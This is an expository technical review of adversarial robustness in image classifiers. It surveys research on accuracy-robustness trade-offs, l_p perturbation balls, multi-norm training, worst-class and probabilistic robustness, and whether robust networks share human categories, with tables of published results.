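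The theorem applies to any classifier, including a neural network trained on unlimited data. But Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict is built into the distribution, because they assume that no classifier is both robust and more than 99% accurate. If the strong feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone without losing accuracy.

Real classifiers seem to use weak features. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training did not. When they trained ordinary classifiers on the most correlated pixels and then added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Prach and Lampert, very faint image components were enough for about 85% accuracy, which also suggests that classifiers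 use weak features. However, a robust classifier that is just as accurate but harder to learn could still exist.

### Exact results for normally distributed classes

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the best possible classifiers for a simpler problem, in which two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ, each with variance 1 in every direction. The adversary can shift each input by an l_2 distance of up to ε, which is smaller than the length of μ.

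If the classes are equally common, the best ordinary classifier is also the best robust one, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. This classifier places a flat boundary halfway between the class means. An attack still causes more errors, but moving the boundary wouldn't reduce them.

When the classes are of unequal size, the best ordinary and best robust classifiers differ. In one of Dobriban and colleagues' examples, μ has length 1, ε is 0.5 and class 1 makes up 20% of the data. The best ordinary classifier predicts class 1 when the input's position along μ is above 0.69, while the best robust classifier uses a threshold of 1.39. The formulas give the following errors.

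| | Best ordinary classifier | Best robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Error under attack | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Clean accuracy on the rare class | 62% | 35% |
| Clean accuracy on the common class | 95% | 99% |

The adversary in effect moves the two means closer together. The input then provides less evidence about its class, so the best classifier relies more on which class is more common. Ordinary accuracy falls by 2.5 points overall, but by much more on the rare class.

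Adding a third class can make the loss of ordinary accuracy jump. Suppose three classes on a line have means of −2, 0 and 2 and make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The best ordinary classifier gives the middle class an interval around zero and has a clean error of 20.5%. With ε = 0.5, the best robust classifier of this kind never outputs the middle class. Its clean error is 31.6%, but its error under attack is 34.7%, compared with 39.9% for the ordinary classifier. An interval narrower than 2ε gives no protection, because the adversary can push every input out of it. The best robust classifier therefore gives a class either a reasonably wide region or none, and a small change in the class proportions can switch it from one to the other.

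Under l_infinity, robustness usually lowers ordinary accuracy even when two classes are equally common. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) show in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* that, for independent features, no accuracy is lost only if the means of all the informative features have the same size and that size is at least ε. They consider this very unlikely in practice.

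The loss of ordinary accuracy can still be tiny. In the earlier example, with one feature of mean 2 and 100 features of mean 0.2, all with variance 1, the best ordinary classifier has a clean error of 0.23%.

| l_infinity limit | Clean error of the best robust classifier | Its error under attack | Ordinary classifier's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.35% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
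| 0.2 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 10.2% |

At a perturbation limit of ε = 0.2, the adversary can erase the 100 weak features, so the robust classifier ignores them and its clean error rises tenfold. At smaller limits, the classifier can still use some of their information. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for two equally common classes and a small enough ε, the loss in clean accuracy is at most a constant times ε². This loss also shrinks exponentially as the best possible clean accuracy approaches 100%.

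They conclude that robust classifiers with near-perfect accuracy may be possible when ε is small, although training rarely produces them. For images, however, Prach and Lampert's results suggest that the usual values of ε are not small compared with some of the useful features that networks rely on.

### An accurate and robust classifier can exist

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that robustness doesn't inherently reduce accuracy. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier can then assign each input to whichever of the K classes has the nearest possible member. If an adversary moves an input by less than r, the input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. The classifier is therefore correct on every input, with or without such an attack.

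The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.21 apart in l_infinity distance, more than three times the separation of 0.063 needed for robustness at a radius of 8/255. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". They object that Tsipras and colleagues' model violates this separation condition, because its normal distributions extend without limit and so the two classes overlap.

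The objection is correct, but distances in a dataset can't show which description fits images. Any realistic sample from the model with 10,000 weak features would also look well separated, even though accuracy and robustness conflict in that model. A lower bound of zero on a training set is weak evidence about the population for the same reason. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove that the population is separated. Building their classifier would also require knowing every possible member of each class, so nobody can build it from a training set.

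On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.84% of clean training images but only 83.51% of clean test images. For an ordinarily trained network, the figures were 100% and 93.81%. Because the adversarially trained network fit the clean training images almost perfectly, its lower test accuracy came almost entirely from poor generalisation.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard method that switches off random units during training. On the house-number dataset SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since both improved, the original network hadn't reached any unavoidable limit. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training by only 1.7 points and slightly lowered its robust accuracy.

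### How limited data can create a cost

Adding correctly labelled perturbed images to the training data can make a network less accurate on clean ones. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen even in linear regression without noise.

In a simplified version of their example, the correct output is the first of two inputs and the second is irrelevant, so the correct weights are (1, 0). A learner without relevant data chooses the smallest weights, (0, 0). After it receives the example (1, 1) with the correct output, 1, the smallest weights that fit are (0.5, 0.5). The first weight has improved, but the second is now wrong. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. A second correctly labelled example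 that is not a multiple of (1, 1) would determine both weights and remove the error.

On this account, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had seen almost the opposite. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they used few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they used many.

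A theoretical study by Yifei Min and others (2020) may reconcile these findings. When perturbations are too small to change the true answer, the drop in ordinary accuracy can first grow with more data and then disappear, but when they are large enough to change it, the drop remains even with unlimited data. Min and others tested this only in simulations.

Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training, the method behind the earlier gains from 500,000 extra images, with both clean and attacked versions of each image. They prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting model's clean error is no higher than that of an ordinarily trained model, and its robust error equals its clean error. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, using a 20-step attack at 8/255.

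| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with the extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with the extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Plain adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them, compared each time with ordinary training on the same images. At smaller perturbation limits, robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training on the labelled images alone. Limited data therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but these experiments can't show whether more data would eliminate the rest.

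Raghunathan and colleagues expect the accuracy cost to be avoidable, because people can classify the perturbed images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore the brittle features that networks use. In later human tests by Bartoldson and colleagues at 8/255, some attacked images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, which also suggests that a small part of the cost on CIFAR-10 could be unavoidable.

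### Does the objective demand too much?

Adversarial training trains a network to give the same class probabilities throughout each perturbation ball. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that this is a mistake. Suppose 90% of people would call an image a cat, but only 70% would call a slightly altered version a cat. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on the altered image is right, but the usual objective penalises it for not giving 0.9, so the true probabilities don't minimise the robust loss.

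Pang and colleagues' alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the network's probabilities at each perturbed point with the true probabilities at that same point, so a network that outputs the true probabilities has zero error. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so developers can't minimise SCORE directly. But if the loss is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, SCORE is at most the usual robust loss plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network. This bound led Pang and colleagues to replace the KL divergence with the squared difference between probabilities.

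On CIFAR-10, the squared loss raised the clean accuracy of an 18-layer TRADES network from 81.47% to 83.50%, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged at about 49%. With plain adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by one point and left clean accuracy about the same. A larger network trained with a million synthetic images reached 88.6% clean accuracy, compared with 85.97% for an earlier version. Most of that gain came from lowering the TRADES weight β from 6 to 3, which barely affected robust accuracy. With β = 6, the squared loss gave only 86.64% clean accuracy.

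SCORE resolves the conflict over probabilities, but not the conflict in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where the attack changes which class is most likely. If a prediction counts as an error only when it differs from the most likely class at the perturbed point, the best ordinary classifier makes no errors, yet an adversary can still make it give the wrong answer about the original input. Pang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the most likely class is the same throughout the ball. They also accept that a trade-off remains in practice when data are limited.

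### The gap in published networks

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without comparing it to that of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel collected these comparisons for the 186 models in VanillaBench. The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Robust models | Shortfall, all matches | Shortfall, same architecture only |
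|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, l_infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same architecture and used a related architecture instead. The estimated loss of accuracy for these models can therefore be too high or too low. For WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, the reference is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%. This is probably too low, because WideResNet-28-10, another smaller network, is listed at 96.0%. With this reference, the most robust l_2 network appears 0.17 points more accurate than an ordinary one.

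The CIFAR-100 figure seems to contain an error. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 network has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match. That implies an accuracy of 95.34% for the match, which is the related network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average gap of 14.0 points from direct matches is therefore a better estimate than 17.5, although it comes from only ten models.

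Direct matches don't isolate the effect of robust training either. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the l_infinity test used extra data, which would probably have helped an ordinary network too. The ordinary accuracies also come from different training recipes. Still, the direct CIFAR-10 difference of 7.9 points is close to those found in controlled experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues (7.9 points) and Yang and colleagues (10.3 points).

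The averages include many older networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under l_infinity have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, about 2.3 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. They are also among the more accurate robust networks, which would be surprising if current training were at an unavoidable limit. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, partly because of newer architectures.

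### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Developers can also combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method by Yatong Bai and others, mixes the outputs of the two without further training. Bunzel reports that it has the highest clean accuracy, 95.23%, of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the l_infinity test.

A simple way to combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one is to take a weighted average, for example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively.

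| Image of a cat | Robust: cat, dog | Ordinary: cat, dog | Mixture: cat, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, robust classifier wrong | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.28 |
| Attacked, robust classifier confident | 0.85, 0.10 | 0, 1 | 0.51, 0.46 |
| Attacked, robust classifier less confident | 0.70, 0.20 | 0, 1 | 0.42, 0.52 |

On the clean image, the ordinary classifier corrects the robust one's mistake. Under attack, the ordinary classifier may be completely wrong, so the mixture is safe only if the robust classifier's lead is more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The mixture therefore works best when the robust classifier is much more confident in its correct answers under attack than in its mistakes on clean images. MixedNUTS applies a nonlinear transformation before combining the outputs, which can widen this difference in confidence.

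The mixture loses robustness on images like the one in the last row, and it needs two networks to classify each image. The limit in the model of Tsipras and colleagues still applies to it, because their theorem covers every classifier. But a single robust network may be far from such a limit, and a mixture can then recover clean accuracy while losing little robustness.

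## Does an l_p ball capture the perturbations that matter?

An l_p ball contains only some of the changes an attacker could make to an image. Real attackers can also rotate a picture, add fog or cover part of it, and they need not keep every pixel value within 8/255 of the original. The ball can also contain changes that should alter the classifier's output.

### Why researchers use l_p balls

Broadly, an adversarial example is any input designed to make a classifier wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) explains that this definition is hard to use because it depends on the true label of every possible input, which usually only people can supply. An l_p ball replaces that human judgement with a formula, so attacks can search the ball, verifiers can prove statements about all of it, and researchers who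 use the same norm and radius can compare results.

Robustness in a small ball is also necessary for wider robustness. If people still see a cat after any change of up to 8/255, a classifier that recognises every picture of a cat must be right throughout the ball. An error inside the ball is therefore a real fault, though a classifier that makes no errors there may still be wrong elsewhere.

A distance that matched human judgement would be better, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as the classification task. If a distance always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly, by finding the nearest example. Finite-order Wasserstein balls don't avoid the problem, because they usually still measure the change to each image with an l_p norm.

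### Robustness to one norm carries over only partly

*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks against attacks in several norms. The networks' average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than under l_infinity alone, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. Networks trained for l_infinity were consistently weakest against l_1 attacks. Scionis and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks don't cover sparse attacks, which change a few values by a large amount.

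Some of this weakness may be unavoidable. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) return to the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and many weak ones. An l_infinity adversary with ε = 0.04 can reverse the 10,000 weak features in the earlier example. An l_1 adversary with ε = 2 can instead use its whole budget to flip the strong feature from 1 to −1.

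| Classifier | Accuracy under l_infinity | Accuracy under l_1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Average of the weak features | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |

No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks. When the l_infinity adversary attacks class 1 and the l_1 adversary attacks class −1, the attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution, so any label a classifier gives such an input is wrong for one of the two classes. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker conflict between l_infinity perturbations and small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

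They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on two kinds of attack at once. The l_infinity limit was 4/255, the l_1 limit was 7.84, and the spatial attack could rotate an image up to 30 degrees and shift it up to 3 pixels. The table gives union accuracy, which counts an image as robust only if it withstands both kinds of attack.

| Training | l_infinity and l_1 | l_infinity and spatial |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity attacks only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
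| Average loss over both attacks | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Loss on the worse attack for each image | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row gives the lower of two accuracies, each from a separate network trained and tested on one kind of attack. Joint training came within about five points of that accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* warns that attacks with several random restarts might lower Tramèr and Boneh's figures, although Tramèr and Boneh describe 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

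Joint training was much less successful on MNIST, where a network trained on l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks had only about 50% union accuracy. Like Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, it had learned to ignore pixels below a threshold. An l_1 or l_2 perturbation can push a dark pixel past the threshold, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so the gradient-based attacks used in training missed these perturbations, while gradient-free attacks found them.

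An adversary can also combine two kinds of change in one image, using part of each budget. Mixing norms gives no advantage against a linear classifier, because the combined change in the score is at most a weighted average of the largest changes each norm allows alone. It also had little effect on the CIFAR-10 network trained on both norms, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing l_infinity noise with rotations and translations did more damage, lowering accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

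### How well does multi-norm training work now?

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) train on the worse of an l_1 and an l_infinity attack for each image. They add a penalty that keeps the network's predictions under the two attacks close together, so that it loses less l_infinity robustness as it learns to resist l_1 attacks. They also combine the adversarial training update with the parts of an ordinary update that point in a similar direction. The table compares 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with radii of 12 in l_1, 0.5 in l_2 and 8/255 in l_infinity.

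| Training | Clean | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three attacks | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Worst of the three attacks | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

An 18-layer network trained only for l_infinity had 84.2% clean accuracy and 47.4% l_infinity accuracy. Protecting against all three norms therefore lowered clean accuracy by about three points and l_infinity accuracy by less than two. RAMP's lead over training on the worst attack is within the variation between runs. Jiang and Singh reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet by fine-tuning larger networks that were already robust to l_infinity.

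These results depend on the radii. A faster method that trains only on l_1 and l_infinity attacks reached 42.4% union accuracy at the radii in the table, not far behind the others. When Jiang and Singh raised the l_2 radius to 1.5, the faster method reached only 25.5%, while training on the worst of all three attacks reached 35.6%. A developer therefore has to decide how large a change in each norm matters before choosing a method.

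Progress on harder datasets remains modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and chooses how to combine them for each image. Compared with the better of two earlier methods, it raised union accuracy over three norms from 15.86% to 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.52% to 39.65% on ImageNet-100.

Training on l_p attacks gives some protection against changes outside the ball. Jiang and Singh tested larger CIFAR-10 networks on common image corruptions and on six attacks not used in training, including fog, snow and elastic distortion.

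| Training | Ordinary corruptions | Unseen attacks, average | All six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 78.2% | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| l_2 | 77.2% | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| l_infinity | 73.4% | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| RAMP | 75.5% | 50.9% | 26.1% |
| A method for ordinary corruptions | 91.1% | 42.7% | 0% |

The method designed for corruptions handled them far better, but an adversary who could choose among the six attacks made it misclassify every image. The l_p networks kept a little accuracy in that test.

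*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) also supports l_p training as a starting point. It took a CIFAR-10 network that was already robust to l_infinity attacks and fine-tuned it for three epochs on one attack at a time. Training on l_p attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which change an image in ways a person could describe, while training on most semantic attacks reduced l_p robustness. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the network already had l_p robustness that fine-tuning could reduce.

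### When a perturbation changes the true label

A classifier can also be too stable. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes "invariance-based" adversarial examples, in which the perturbation changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. If the ball contains such an image, the robust risk counts the right answer for it as an error.

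Tramèr and colleagues looked for these images on MNIST. For each test digit, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test digit within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

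| l_infinity limit | Automated changes that succeeded | Handmade changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At ε = 0.3, an attack designed to fool a network usually leaves a digit readable, but a change with the same ε can also be designed to fool people, by dimming one stroke and brightening the place where another digit would have a stroke.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed labels that people considered wrong.

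At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network gave the same label as people on 33% of the images whose label had changed, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network did so on none. These percentages come from only a few dozen images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of radii and found that a larger training radius led to less agreement with people's labels.

A classifier can have high robust test accuracy and still miss perturbations that change the true class, because a dataset can contain features that are more robust than the true label. Suppose the true class is the sign of a feature equal to 0.5 or −0.5, and a second feature, equal to 1 or −1, almost always has the same sign in the dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature has almost perfect robust accuracy at ε = 0.9. But a change of 0.6 to the first feature can reverse its sign, and so the true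 class, without changing the classifier's answer. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature like the second one, since it helps to identify an 8 in this tidy dataset but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

No single radius suits every change to a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation of l_2 length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A network that ignores every perturbation of that length would miss the pineapple, and one trained at a smaller radius might still react to harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues also cite one study in which an l_infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

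The usual reply is to choose a smaller radius. The standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is well below these values, although Bartoldson and colleagues found that some images attacked at that limit no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Tramèr and colleagues object that even MNIST networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. But they tested those networks on changes of 0.3 or more, which lie outside the training ball, so the wrong answers were a side effect of training and not required by its objective.

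Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as l_infinity noise made networks agree with people more often. At large radii, they still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

### The average can hide weak classes

The robust risk takes the worst case over perturbations but averages over images, so it can be low even when an entire class is poorly protected. *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) defines the worst-class robust risk as the highest robust risk among the K classes. An 18-layer TRADES network had 48.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only 21.7% on its weakest class. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference. On CIFAR-100, the average was 23.57% and the weakest class had 1%.

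A larger network didn't help. With a wide 34-layer network, TRADES's average rose to 51.22%, but its weakest class had only 20.9%.

Worst-class adversarial training (WAT), Li and Liu's method, gives a weight to each class and another to the overall average. After each epoch, it measures the losses on held-out images and updates the weights:

new weight of class k ∝ exp(η · sum of its held-out losses so far)

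Classes with persistently high losses therefore gain weight. The parameter η determines how strongly the method favours them, as these results for the 18-layer network show.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, weakest class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.11% | 64.6% | 48.64% | 21.7% |
| WAT, η = 0.05 | 81.76% | 69.3% | 47.05% | 28.1% |
| WAT, η = 0.1 | 80.98% | 69.5% | 46.04% | 30.1% |
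| WAT, η = 0.5 | 79.30% | 67.3% | 43.98% | 31.1% |

With η = 0.05, the weakest class gained 6.4 points, while the average fell by 1.6 points. That would probably be worthwhile for a road-sign classifier, where one badly protected sign could cause an accident.

Guarantees for the weakest class also require more data. Li and Liu's bound on the gap between performance on training data and on new data has a term that grows with √K, because each class has only 1/K of the examples. With ten classes, this term is about three times as large as in the bound for the average. None of this is an argument against the l_p ball itself, since developers can use worst-class training with any set of perturbations.

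### Is the worst case too strict?

Under the robust risk, one harmful perturbation in a ball counts as much as a million. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose to count an image as an error only if more than a share ρ of random perturbations in its ball cause a mistake:

probabilistic robust risk = share of examples (x, y) for which P[prediction at x + δ ≠ y] > ρ

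If the network classifies 0.5% of the perturbed versions of a cat picture as "dog", the picture counts as an error under the robust risk but not under this risk with ρ = 1%.

For two normally distributed classes and an l_2 ball, Robey and colleagues prove that the difference between the best probabilistic robust risk and the best ordinary risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of features. This holds for any fixed ρ above zero. The difference shrinks because random perturbations in high dimensions rarely point in the harmful direction. With 3,072 features, 99% of the perturbations in the ball move an input by less than 0.042ε in a given direction. Requiring a linear classifier to be right on 99% of them is therefore like defending against an adversary who picks the worst perturbation from a ball with about 4% of the radius.

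The training method draws random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the fraction ρ of them with the highest loss. The next table gives its CIFAR-10 results at an l_infinity radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Images right on at least 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
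| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method nearly preserved ordinary accuracy and did best on its own measure. But it gave no protection against an attacker, who can search for the remaining 1% of perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues question whether developers need separate methods even for random perturbations. In their PRBench comparison, adversarial training scored 98.01% on the 99% criterion and Robey and colleagues' method scored 92.56%. These figures, like PRBench's average scores, exclude images that a network misclassifies before any perturbation, so the next table also shows them multiplied by clean accuracy.

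| Training | Clean accuracy | Met the 99% criterion, among images first classified correctly | Approximate share of all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89% | 3 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83% | 61 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 85% | 160 |

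AT-PR is a hybrid that trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors. It kept 44.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to ordinary adversarial training's 46.34%. On this fuller count, simple noise training did best. Robey and colleagues' method did worse than in their own experiments, largely because its clean accuracy was about four points lower. So the case for a separate probabilistic method looks weak at this radius.

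### Do robust networks share human categories?

Tiny perturbations rarely change how people categorise an image, so one might expect robust networks to place category boundaries where people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L networks trained on ImageNet at an l_infinity radius of 4/255.

For each pair of networks, an evolutionary search adjusted the inputs of an image generator until the two networks confidently classified the image differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". The researchers made 1,008 images using eight categories. Sixty people then chose between the networks' two categories for a selection of the images, with ten people judging each image.

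| Who predicts a person's choice | Images | Share of choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The four networks | made to split that network from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The majority of other people | the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| The four networks | made to split two other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | all 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. The figures in the first row are partly due to the search, which looked for disagreement between networks. The two target networks always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average across the four networks had to be about 50%. A single network could still have scored higher. In simulations where one network's judgements matched people's, that network predicted 85.5–87.9% of choices. The result therefore shows that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the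 others, even on images where all ten people agreed.

The 17 other networks are a fairer measure of typical agreement, because the search had not targeted them. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3%. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a network's agreement with people and its robust accuracy.

Earlier studies had found signs of better alignment. In a 2020 study by Tal Golan and others on MNIST and CIFAR-10, people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Other researchers found that images designed to change a robust network's response also changed human judgements and activity in monkeys' visual cortex. These findings are compatible with the new ones, because robust networks may be more like people than ordinary networks are and still be far from human. The 2026 study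 included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training improved agreement.

The networks did not fail at the task they were trained for, because the search wasn't limited to small changes to real photographs and the robust risk covers only inputs inside the balls around the data. Reznik and colleagues suggest that classifiers which also model what images of each class look like might do better outside those balls. Such classifiers predicted human judgements better on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but this has not been tested on ImageNet.
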